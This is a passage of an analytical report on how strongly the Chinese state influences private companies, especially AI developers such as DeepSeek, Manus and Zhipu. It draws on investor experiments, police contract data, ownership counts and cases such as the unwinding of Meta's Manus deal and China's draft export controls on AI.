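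Investment records alone can't show whether managers like this arrangement, because government investors tend to be richer than others and a manager who took their money may have had no other offer. So in late 2019 the researchers ran an experiment with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that collects data on the industry and introduces managers to investors. They asked managers at 688 fund firms to each rate 20 invented investors from 1 to 10.

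A computer program assembled each profile at random from details such as the investor's capital, headquarters and relationship to the government. One described an institution in Guangdong with 1 billion yuan in capital, "established by a state-owned firm funded by the provincial government". Because the program assigned government ties at random, the profiles with ties were otherwise much like those without. The researchers could then estimate

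$$\text{rating} = a + \beta \times \text{government ties} + \text{effects of the other details} + \text{chance}$$

where β is the number of points that government ties add or subtract. Managers had a reason to answer honestly, since Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. The instructions also told them to assume that the investor was already interested, so a low rating should not reflect a fear of rejection.

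| Who rated, and what tie the investor had | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| All managers, any government tie | −0.114 |
| All managers, central government | −0.327 |
| All managers, provincial government | −0.112 |
| All managers, local government | +0.105 (could be chance) |
| Managers of private firms, any tie | −0.173 |
| Managers of firms with some state ownership, any tie | +0.016 (could be chance) |

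The managers' dislike of government investors is real but small next to an average rating of 6.4. Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that it amounts to nearly $70 million in forgone investment, though they concede that their design is not suited to measuring exact magnitudes. When they compared each manager's ratings only with that manager's other ratings, the overall effect shrank to −0.079. The difference between private and part-state firms was then no longer statistically significant, but the dislike among private firms' managers still was. Managers of the best-performing private firms disliked government investors most.

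In 2021 the researchers asked 361 of the firms why a typical manager might hesitate to accept government investment. The most common answer was that government investors interfere in investment decisions after they have put money in. The main attraction was help from local governments, which is consistent with the experiment, where firms showed no dislike of local investors.

Private managers who resent political interference evidently have aims of their own, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket assumption of state control. But they resent interference because they expect it, so their answers also suggest that state money often brings influence.

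Managers may also accept an investor they dislike. In a parallel experiment, 312 investors rated invented fund managers, and already having government investors raised a manager's rating more than anything else tested (0.65 points). A government stake can therefore be a credential that helps a firm raise private money, which is a commercial reason to accept one.

### What police contracts did for facial-recognition companies

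The state can also influence a company by buying from it. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman examined 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Only 1,095 of the companies appeared in the contracts.

A police contract can give a company images it could hardly buy elsewhere. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The company that runs such a system can use the images to train its software, then adapt the software for commercial uses such as tracking customers in shops. But police work also takes up engineers who could have been working on commercial products, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

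Simply comparing companies with and without police contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose the better companies. Beraja and colleagues instead compared two groups that both won police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median area, and data-poor otherwise. They then calculated

$$\text{effect of data} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{data-rich}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{data-poor}}$$

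where "before" and "after" refer to the number of software products a company had registered with the industry ministry. Over three years, data-rich contracts led to about 1.9 additional commercial products, an increase of 20%, and 2.9 additional products for government use. Commercial output also rose after data-poor contracts, so the 1.9 products measure what the data added and not the full benefit of working for the police.

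The companies with data-rich contracts were already older and better funded. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for age, funding and past output. The measurements are imprecise, because cameras are only a proxy for the data a company received, and the program that sorted products into commercial and government ones was right about 72% of the time. A count of products also does not measure how well they sold.

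Given this result, a police contract is an ambiguous sign of state control. Selling to the police ties a company to the state, but on average it also helped companies make more products for private customers. The data contain no evidence that officials chose those products. In the terms used earlier, this is state support with a commercial side effect. However, a company that needs police data has a reason to keep the police happy, and the study did not measure what it would do for them in return.

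A second paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why police were buying facial recognition. It matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020 with police purchases of the technology in the same area. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 more incidents in a quarter) was followed by an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter (roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7).

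A third factor, such as rapid growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore isolated the unrest they could attribute to local weather, which affects whether people gather but should not make the police want cameras. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. This is probably too high, because the method divides the data at random and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24, but all of these estimates are positive.

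Beraja and colleagues found that companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more pieces of software within two years, or 49% more, including commercial software. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although the data included only 176 export deals. The researchers warn against concluding that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation. The purchases do show how the state can shape an industry without owning any of it. Police spending led more companies to make the product that police departments wanted, much as any large customer's spending would.

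### How far state ownership reaches

Estimates of how many Chinese companies belong to the state depend heavily on how "belong" is defined. CSIS's *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms* collects several estimates, including two from teams that traced owners through China's company register. Franklin Allen and colleagues counted companies by the size of the state's stake. Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Zheng Michael Song and Xin Wang looked for private owners who had gone into business with the state.

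| Definition | Companies | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly state-owned, official register | 133,223 | 2017 |
| State holds a majority or otherwise controls, official survey | 325,800 | 2017 |
| State holds at least 50%, traced by Allen's team | 539,238 | 2017 |
| State holds at least 30%, traced by Allen's team | 628,554 | 2017 |
| Within three steps of a state owner, Bai's team | 978,609 | 2019 |
| Any connection to a state owner, Bai's team | 3,621,610 | 2019 |

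Bai's team called a private owner directly connected if the owner held at least 10% of a joint venture with a state body or state company. It called owners indirectly connected if they had formed a joint venture with a connected owner but not with the state. East Hope, a private conglomerate, is typical of the large groups. In 2019 the family behind it held at least 10% of 236 companies. Of these, 26 were joint ventures, including 14 with state owners.

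Of the 1,000 largest private owners in China, 78% had a direct or indirect connection to the state, and the number of directly connected owners nearly tripled between 2000 and 2019. State connections are rare among small businesses, however. China had about 37.5 million registered companies in 2019, and even the broadest definition in the table covers fewer than one in ten of them.

A private company's ties to state firms can also result from ordinary commercial expansion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which generally emphasises state control, notes that private companies have often had to form joint ventures with local state firms to enter regional markets. A company that did this to reach customers in ten provinces would have ten state partners.

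A state partner is therefore weak evidence of state direction. Suppose every state-directed company had one, and so did 78% of commercial companies. Finding a state partner would raise the probability of state direction from 50% to only 56%. Finding that a large company had none would be much more informative, because it would rule out state direction under these assumptions.

Chen and Rithmire studied ownership by looking at investors. Rithmire reported in Good Authority that state-owned firms controlled over 90% of the assets of China's 1,000 largest investment firms and that government shareholding firms held minority stakes in more than 2,500 listed companies. Drawing mainly on cases, Chen and Rithmire concluded that such money does not necessarily produce effective agents of Beijing. In one case, the government spent more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) to support share prices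 after the 2015 stock market crash, and brokers colluded with people who wanted to sell. CEFC China Energy, a private company, hinted at close ties to Chinese leaders as it expanded abroad. Its bribery angered Western officials, and the Chinese authorities detained its head in 2018.

A few such cases refute the claim that state-backed companies always serve Beijing. But they don't help estimate how often those companies do, because failures and scandals attract far more attention than quiet compliance.

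### State stakes, subsidies and performance

According to CSIS, China spent more than twice as much as the United States on supporting companies in 2019, even without counting favourable treatment in public purchasing. Allen's team found that majority state-owned firms performed worse, as one might expect if that support mainly served political goals. But companies in which the central state held 10% to 30% grew 73% faster than purely private ones, and those with a state stake of up to 10% had profit rates 7.6% higher on average.

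A small state stake might help a company by bringing it loans, permits and contracts. Equally, state investors might buy into companies that are already doing well. Allen's figures fit both explanations, and only a study design like the one used for the police contracts could distinguish between them.

Among fund managers, by contrast, Colonnelli and colleagues found that the typical firm with some state ownership earned an annual return of about 23%, compared with 31% for private firms. The gap remained when they compared firms of similar size in the same places. State money could help the companies that receive it grow faster but earn lower returns for those who invest it, for example if officials favour poorer regions or safe projects.

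Incompetence would also produce low returns, so they don't prove political direction. The experiment suggests a third possible explanation, that the best private managers avoid government investors, leaving the state with weaker managers even when its officials choose as well as they can.

### Whether ownership is the right thing to measure

All the counts above assume that a larger state stake means more state control. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) dispute this in *Beyond Ownership*. They argue that ownership is a poor guide to the state's influence because private companies also depend on the state. The state can also have less control over a company than its stake suggests. They infer from executive pay at state companies that the state has limited control over its managers, and they find that it often fails to carry out major decisions at companies it owns.

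Their argument undermines the common shortcut of calling state-owned companies tools of Beijing and private ones free. But it does not support the blanket assumption of state control. If the state struggles to control companies it owns outright, it is unlikely to have complete control over those it does not own.

Chinese law also separates ownership from control. The Commission cites work by Milhaupt and the legal scholar Li-Wen Lin on what they call the state's "super-control rights". A private shareholder needs 3% of a company to nominate a director, but a state shareholder can nominate one with a stake of any size. In effect, a state shareholder can also veto deals that would transfer state assets. A 1% state stake in an affiliate of the social media company Weibo came with one of the affiliate's three board seats.

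Under this reading of the law, the national AI fund could nominate a director at DeepSeek even though it owns less than 1% of the company. The shareholders would still have to approve the nominee, and Liang apparently holds nearly all the votes. The right would therefore be useful to the fund mainly if Liang thought it unwise to reject its nominee.

Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Milhaupt also measured the Party's influence by comparing how often state and private companies had written the Party into their charters. The Party told state companies to make this change but did not require it of private ones, and far fewer private companies made it. Adding such a clause voluntarily shows something about a private company, though perhaps only that it wants an easy way to please officials. The absence of a clause is less informative, because officials can ask a company for favours whether or not its charter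 mentions the Party.

The idea of party-state capitalism is the broadest challenge to ownership figures. In *Party-State Capitalism in China*, Rithmire, Margaret Pearson and Kellee Tsai argue that the older term "state capitalism" no longer fits China because the Party now manages the economy for its own political survival. They identify three signs of this change: the party-state is encroaching on markets, state and private ownership are blending in both function and interest, and dealings with foreign capital have become political. In *The State and Capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) similarly describe a system in which the party-state expects markets to serve its goals.

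This is the best scholarly support for treating private companies with suspicion, and it explains why a company's legal form may reveal little. But Rithmire and the co-authors write that the party-state's hold over capital still has "deficits", some of which result from its own attempts at control. Rithmire also helped write the study that found no evidence of reliable agents. That finding is compatible with this thesis because the Party can extend its reach into many more companies and still fail to get what it wants from some of them.

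The thesis describes the direction of a whole economy, so it gives no probability that a particular company will follow the state's wishes. It does suggest comparing how private and state companies respond when the Party declares something a matter of national security. They should respond similarly if politics matters more than ownership, but private companies should resist more or look for ways around the Party's demands if ownership still matters a great deal.

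### From averages to a single AI company

DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun were founded in 2023, after the data in all these studies end. How well the findings apply to these companies depends on what caused each result.

The finding about government data probably applies least well to companies that develop language models. Police cameras record faces on a scale that no private company could match, whereas language models learn largely from text and code that developers can gather themselves. These developers lack computing power instead. By analogy, a city that gives one of them cheap access to chips may have a similar effect to a police department that shares its video. The analogy is limited because a company can use the same images for police and commercial software at once, but a chip that is running a government project cannot train a commercial model at the same time.

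The dislike of government investors is more likely to carry over to AI developers. It was strongest among successful private firms, and the leading AI developers are successful and mostly private. It was also stronger among managers who invested in newer industries than among those in state-dominated ones such as mining and construction, although that comparison covered only 236 firms. DeepSeek seems to share this dislike, since it refused to give most of its state-owned investors any votes.

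Companies have become less free to act on a preference for private investors since 2019. Managers in the experiment compared government and private investors who were equally willing to invest. Most new venture money now comes from the state, so a founder who prefers private investors may not find enough of them.

The political climate has also changed, so the older studies could understate the state's influence. If the party-state capitalism thesis is right, the Party's demands on private companies were growing while the researchers collected their data, and may have grown further since. But regulators softened the generative AI rules in 2023, so the trend does not hold in every area.

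Even a result that transfers perfectly is weak evidence about any one company. Ratings in the fund managers' experiment had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If they followed a bell curve, a random rating of an investor without government ties would be higher than a random rating of an otherwise similar investor with them only about 52% of the time, or about 55% if the ties were to the central government. The managers' average dislike of government ties is well established, but using it to guess one manager's opinion would be barely more accurate than chance.

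The opposite mistake is to dismiss an average because one company departs from it. Liang's control of DeepSeek does not disprove the finding that state investors often interfere, and CEFC's misconduct does not prove that private companies usually embarrass Beijing. An average is a reasonable starting estimate when an observer knows nothing else about a company, but it should count for less as the observer learns more about that company.

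Researchers cannot easily run the same kind of study on the leading AI developers because there are too few of them. Suppose five of ten developers received subsidised computing power. A simple comparison with the other five would reliably detect an effect only if it were about two standard deviations or larger. The effect of government data on facial-recognition companies was about a tenth of one standard deviation, which Beraja's team could detect because they had hundreds of contract winners to compare. Observers of the leading AI developers have to rely instead on detailed records of particular decisions, especially those in which the state's wishes conflicted with the company's commercial interest.

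## What companies do when state and commercial interests conflict

An observer learns little when a company does what the state wants if the company would have done the same thing for money. Conflicts between the state's wishes and the company's interests are more informative. A company's actions before officials step in help to show who sets its goals, while its response to an order mostly shows how much power the state has, since almost every company obeys.

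A company's conduct before officials intervene is evidence of how it handles conflicts with the state only if the company knew, or could easily guess, that officials wanted something else. Officials sometimes decide late and ministries disagree, so several well-known clashes are less informative than they appear.

### Ant's listing and Alibaba's fine

In October 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba, was about to raise $37 billion in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. On 24 October Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised China's financial regulators at a conference in Shanghai. The authorities halted the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba $2.75 billion for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The halt came ten days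 after Ma's speech and the fine more than five months after it, though Lin presents both penalties as a response that came a month after the speech.

The motive behind these well-documented events is unclear. Regulators had reason to worry about Ant regardless of Ma's speech, because it arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. Competition authorities in other countries also fine dominant platforms. Still, the regulators had let the listing reach its final days, which suggests the speech at least affected the timing.

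Ma, Ant's controlling shareholder, would hardly have attacked the regulators in public just before the listing if the state had been setting the company's goals. The halt and the fine were severe state constraints that took away a source of money and a sales practice, but Alibaba then decided for itself what to do instead. Its chief executive has given a commercial reason for its later spending on AI. Other executives probably learned from Ma's experience to keep their complaints private, which makes later disagreements harder for outsiders to see.

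### Huawei chips or Nvidia chips

Beijing wants Chinese developers to buy Huawei's Ascend chips so that the country depends less on American suppliers. Developers want the best hardware they can get, which usually means Nvidia's. Lin writes that Beijing is blocking companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally acquire, and Chan has described Beijing's limits on the H200. These restrictions suggest that companies would otherwise buy the American chips.

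How the companies have responded is less clear. DeepSeek worked to run V4 on Huawei's chips, but either official pressure or a shortage of Nvidia chips could explain that. Running a finished model is also separate from training one, so a developer could serve its customers on Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for research. Server prices rose sharply during DeepSeek's autumn funding talks, which suggests that demand for Nvidia hardware in China has not disappeared.

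Lin also describes sophisticated smuggling networks that bring restricted chips into China through South-East Asia and the Middle East. These purchases evade American law, but they don't necessarily defy Beijing. The Chinese government wants customers for Huawei, yet it may still be glad when a leading lab gets hardware that Washington meant to deny it. A smuggled chip would be strong evidence against state direction only if Chinese officials were known to have told the buyer not to get it, and Lin names no laboratory that went ahead after such a warning. The chip case is therefore good evidence that the state constrains companies, but only slight evidence that they resist.

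### Manus and Meta

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. When the product came out, Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm O'Melveny. A few months later the company moved to Singapore.

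| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Manus launches its agent |
| Summer 2025 | It moves its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and lays off staff in China |
| December 2025 | Meta completes its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will check whether the deal complied with the law |
| 27 April 2026 | The NDRC orders the parties to unwind the deal |
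| June 2026 | Meta cuts Manus off from its data systems, and early investors plan a buyback |
| September 2026 | Manus is independent again under its founding team |

The founders wanted foreign customers and, eventually, a rich foreign buyer, while Beijing wanted to keep the technology and the people who had built it. Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the founders moved to Singapore partly to get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, so the move was not simply an escape from Beijing.

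Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's January statement mentioned export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. The April order relied on none of these. According to O'Melveny, the office that reviews foreign investments for national security issued the order in one sentence, without explanation. Export controls would not have let officials reverse a change of ownership, and a competition case would have required evidence and a published, reasoned decision. The security review gave officials the most discretion, though they had never before used it to undo a completed deal.

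The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, and O'Melveny infers that officials wanted to look past the Singapore registration to the Chinese business behind it. Officials could also put pressure on the founders directly. According to Prior, Beijing barred the two founders from leaving China, and a foreign registration cannot protect a founder who is in the country.

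Unwinding the deal took months. Meta separated its data from Manus's and told staff to wind the product down, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report of a $2 billion buyback involving Tencent and the Chinese venture firms HongShan and ZhenFund. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August it told users that it would delete some data created since Meta's purchase, citing unspecified regulatory requirements, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported the return to independence on 3 September.

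A company pursuing goals set by the state would be very unlikely to leave the country, dismiss its Chinese staff and sell itself to Meta. But there is no public record of an official objecting before January 2026, when the sale was already complete. The founders seem to have bet that Beijing would let them go, rather than openly defying it. Their later compliance is almost no evidence of their aims, because neither they nor Meta had much choice.

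The order and the ministry's statement are public, so the main events are about as well established as any in Chinese AI policy. The evidence for the exit bans and the buyback comes from press reports. These events show that the state restricted who may own the company, but they don't suggest that officials decided what its agent should do.

### Permission to travel

In September 2026, Prior described new rules that let the authorities stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving China if their expertise bears on "industrial and technological security". The rules target batteries, rare earths and AI. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Prior, leading researchers, founders and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed government approval to travel abroad. Prior's article is second-hand and says Meta only attempted to buy Manus, so it is a weak source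 for the exact terms of the rules. The travel approvals are easier to believe because they fit earlier reports about DeepSeek employees' passports.

A company with customers abroad needs people who can visit them. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told the broadcaster DW that firms cannot easily replace an engineer who is unable to board a plane. But an employer may also see an advantage in a travel ban, because it makes it harder for American labs to hire its researchers. The ban does not stop Chinese AI companies from hiring one another's researchers, which they do constantly. Lin describes firms from ByteDance to Tencent offering millions to recruit their rivals' staff. The clearest conflict is therefore between the state and the individual researcher, and the companies' silence does not show whether they object or approve.

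The rules constrain people but do not set a research programme. Officials could still use them to direct companies, because deciding case by case whether a founder may attend a conference gives them leverage. There is no public evidence that officials have traded travel permission for decisions about models. Their main worry may not be AI. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, attributes the new controls to fear of economic weakness and of money and skilled people leaving the country.

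### Intervention after success

Ant, DeepSeek and Manus were all valuable before the central government restricted them. This fits Singer and Sheehan's finding that Beijing tightens its control of technology when it feels strong. Lin similarly argues that the Party is better at collecting the benefits of competition than at governing it.

Forecasts depend on whether the state directs companies from the start or usually intervenes once they have succeeded. The state's plans are a good guide to companies' next products only in the first case. In the second, the owners of a successful company should expect limits on who can buy it and where its staff can go. Dates help to distinguish the two. An instruction issued before a company's decision may have caused it, while a rule issued afterwards did not, although an unpublished warning could have come before the decision.

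An intervention against one company also serves as a warning to the next. Suppose a founder can sell to an American buyer for $2 billion or to a Chinese one for $1.2 billion. If Beijing cancels the foreign sale, the founder ends up with a damaged company worth $0.5 billion. With a probability *p* of cancellation, the foreign sale is worth, in billions of dollars,

$$(1-p) \times 2 + p \times 0.5$$

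If the founder thinks *p* is 5%, the foreign sale is worth about $1.9 billion and is clearly the better choice. After the Manus order, the founder might put *p* at 60%. The foreign sale is then worth $1.1 billion, so the founder sells at home. These invented numbers illustrate how a company can change course without receiving any instruction, and without anyone outside it learning that it gave something up.

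Beijing has given founders other reasons to raise their estimates. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials investigated whether several AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In June 2026 the government also tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Lin concludes that every Chinese founder building for foreign markets now expects early freedom to give way to government direction. "Direction" is too strong a word for what happened to Manus, because a founder who gives up on selling the company to Meta can still choose among many products and customers.

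### Price cuts and provincial champions

In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. The following year the central government launched its campaign against involution, calling on industries from electric cars to AI to compete on quality instead of price. AI companies kept cutting prices. By June 2026, DeepSeek had announced a permanent 75% price cut for V4-Pro, and Lin expected rivals to retaliate.

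DeepSeek's price cut may not show a company ignoring what Beijing wants, because the government's own wishes conflict. Cheap models help meet the AI Plus initiative's adoption targets, so an official responsible for adoption would have welcomed the cut. The campaign was also a general appeal that nobody enforced, and a company might disregard such an appeal even if the state set its goals. A lower price may also reflect cheaper engineering rather than a willingness to lose money. The price cuts are therefore modest evidence against state direction, much weaker than an open refusal to obey an order would be.

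According to Lin, provincial governments compete to claim credit for the next DeepSeek. A developer with a city's support can keep cutting prices against the central government's wishes, and so receive state support while frustrating a state policy. Calling such a company "state-controlled" doesn't specify which part of the state controls it.

Rivalry between provinces can also give a company some bargaining power. If several provinces want a successful AI developer, it can choose the one that offers the best computing power and the fewest conditions. But a developer that needs a provincial subsidy to survive has much less freedom, and Lin does not say how many developers are in each position. The claim about provincial rivalry is based mainly on one opinion essay, though China has seen the same rivalry in batteries, solar panels and electric cars, where it led to severe overcapacity.

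### Why the companies give their models away

Open-weight model releases are the hardest case because observers disagree about whether state and commercial interests conflict at all. In their November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee call these releases a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite the State Council's instruction to build an open-source ecosystem and quote researchers at a state academy who described an approach that combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Under this approach, foreigners adopt the models because they are cheap and then find it hard to stop using them.

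This is good evidence that some people in the Chinese state see a strategic benefit, but it does not establish that they caused the releases, because academics can describe what companies are already doing and officials can endorse it. State money is also a poor explanation for DeepSeek's releases, since the company published R1 more than a year before it had a state investor.

Lin's explanation begins with a shortage of chips. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough computing power to serve every customer, while one that publishes its weights lets customers use their own hardware. Developers around the world then adapt the model and build products on it, and the company can later earn money from that user base. Stanford HAI and DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces the pressure on Chinese developers to two shocks in autumn 2022: the United States restricted exports of advanced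 chips in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Chinese developers had to catch up just as the best hardware became harder to get.

Lin goes too far, though, in presenting open weights as one of the only ways to survive. Alibaba and ByteDance had large businesses to fall back on, and both have closed models as well as open ones. Lin also cites no internal documents or interviews showing what the companies were thinking. And the two explanations overlap. Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases add to the shortage, so if Lin is right that the shortage makes publishing attractive, Beijing encouraged open releases partly by accident.

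| Evidence | If the state planned the releases | If competition and scarce chips drove them |
|---|---|---|
| The State Council calls for an influential open-source ecosystem | Expected | Likely, since officials often endorse what already works |
| DeepSeek published R1 without state investors | Possible, if officials used other means | Expected |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu each keep some models closed | Awkward, unless the plan covered only some models | Expected |
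| Newer licences make some large users negotiate separate terms | Expected, if the plan was to charge once users depended on the models | Expected, since investors want revenue |

The middle two rows favour competition as the explanation, and the other rows don't favour any. None of the rows rules out a mixture in which companies began publishing for their own reasons and the state later decided the practice served its interests.

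### The talks on foreign access

The state's interest in open models became less certain in mid-2026. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the commerce ministry led a series of meetings with technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and NDRC officials attended. Participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

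Three anonymous people described the talks, though some details came from only one or two of them. Two said officials had not decided how broad any restrictions would be, and that they might apply only to future models. They also said the authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model skilled at exploiting software flaws. The restrictions Beijing was considering were similar to an order Washington had given Anthropic in June to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models.

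On 17 July, nine days after the report, Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" at a conference in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) notes the tension between the speech and the talks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same day and called it the world's largest open model by number of parameters. It was the opening day of China's leading AI conference, when any company would want to show a new product, so the timing is weak evidence of coordination with the government.

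Two economic bodies were still discussing with companies when open releases should stop, while the country's leader promoted open models to the world. If the releases had been part of a settled plan, officials would probably have decided when to stop them in advance, so this fits a government reacting to something the companies had started. It is weaker evidence about why the companies started, because a state can lose control of a plan or change it.

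The House committees interpret the possible restrictions as the next stage of the strategy, in which dependence on a cheap product becomes a disadvantage for those who adopted it. But if releasing models and restricting them both count as evidence of the same strategy, neither is strong evidence for it. A more specific version would predict that Beijing will restrict the models and services foreigners already depend on.

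The government's next step did not match that prediction. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including through open-source releases. It also exempts foreign access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's servers. The controls would apply to moving restricted technology abroad, such as installing a controlled model on foreign servers.

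| Subject | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Export banned |
| Agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure | Export banned |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Export restricted, whatever their size |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Export restricted |
| Foreign access through apps, websites and APIs | Not covered |
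| Technology already public | Not covered |

Most of the details come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises the post. The post also listed three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable. Companies had to register certain transfers immediately, although public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. On 22 October the account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

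A company's freedom to publish its weights depends largely on how the licensing works. AsiaOne reports "simplified" licensing for open-source exports, while *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes it as automatic. Automatic licensing would mainly inform the state of what companies are publishing, whereas a power to refuse would let officials block the most advanced releases. The approvals for DeepSeek and MiniMax came within a week, which suggests that the government did not intend to stop all open releases, although a state-affiliated source has little reason to publicize refusals.

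The draft fits the pattern described earlier as constraint, in which companies propose releases and the state decides which to allow. A weaker version of the House committees' argument still holds, because exempting online services while controlling the underlying technology could make future foreign customers more dependent on Chinese servers. Companies might also like that, since they can charge for every use of an online service.

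What the companies said in the meetings would be much better evidence. If Alibaba argued for continued release and officials overruled it, that would be a conflict between company and state. If it asked for restrictions to protect its technology from competitors, the state would be serving the company's interest. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu did not respond to Reuters' questions.

### The conflicts nobody sees

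Defenders of the blanket assumption can object that all these cases come from a biased sample. A founder who moves to Singapore and sells to Meta makes headlines, while one who drops a plan after a phone call from an official does not. Suppose there are 100 conflicts, and companies quietly give way in 80 and resist in 20. If the public learns of half the cases of resistance but only one in twenty of the concessions, then

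$$\text{share of known cases showing resistance} = \frac{0.5 \times 20}{0.5 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 80} = \frac{10}{14} \approx 71\%$$

Someone relying on the news would think that companies usually resist, when in fact they usually give way. The objection is valid, within limits. Like Chen and Rithmire's cases, Ant and Manus can disprove a claim about all companies but cannot show how often companies resist.

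Successful evasion is also hidden, because a company that buys forbidden chips has good reason to keep quiet, and so does an official who failed to stop it. The best-known conflicts are ones that the state won, partly because Beijing publishes orders that it wants other companies to notice. Outsiders may therefore underestimate how often companies quietly obey or disobey, and they cannot tell which way the known cases are skewed without knowing which is more common.

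This problem is much smaller for decisions that are public whether or not a company complies, such as pricing and open-weight releases. Customers would have noticed if AI companies had stopped cutting prices when the campaign against involution began, so the continued cuts are not just visible exceptions in a mostly obedient industry. Developers abroad would also soon notice if a leading lab stopped releasing open-weight models.

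The October draft may create another example. If its threshold of 2 trillion parameters takes effect and developers want to avoid applying for licences, an unusual number of new models should appear just below it. Such a cluster would be evidence of quiet compliance that did not depend on leaks. The test would work less well for open-weight models if their licences are automatic, because developers would gain little by staying under the limit.

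## Accusations of work for the state and how courts have tested them

American officials and members of Congress have accused several Chinese AI companies of working for the Chinese state or its armed forces, usually without publishing all their evidence. A few Chinese companies have challenged similar claims in court. Their cases concern the Defense Department's Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, and an earlier list under a different law. Judges have so far assessed the evidence against a drug-research contractor and makers of phones, drones and car sensors, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are now on the Section 1260H list too.

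### The House report on Zhipu and state support

The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's computer warfare branch. Another covers state support for AI developers, and a third is classified. In the foreword, the chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. NIST called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

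This is good evidence that the model is dangerous but weak evidence that Zhipu works for the Cyberspace Force. A military hacking unit would want such a model, but so would a criminal gang or a security company, and all of them can download it. The Commerce Department said in January 2025 that Zhipu was helping to modernise China's military through AI research, which Zhipu denied. The department's listing does not show how officials reached that conclusion. A version built for the military, or joint work by named researchers, would be much stronger evidence.

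The chairmen's South Korean example has a similar weakness. Hackers breached several large banks there in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack shows how people can use an open model, but not whether its developer works for the state.

The charge that the state supports AI developers is better founded. Share registers and funding terms confirm that state money has reached several of them. The committees' argument that this support helps keep prices low is plausible today, but DeepSeek offered cheap models before it had any state investor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation focused on where the models come from, how their developers train them and how companies acquire them. The American customers who gave evidence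 know a lot about prices and performance but are unlikely to know what a Chinese ministry tells Zhipu.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this support went beyond access to the company's open models, and cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records. Reuters could not verify the records.

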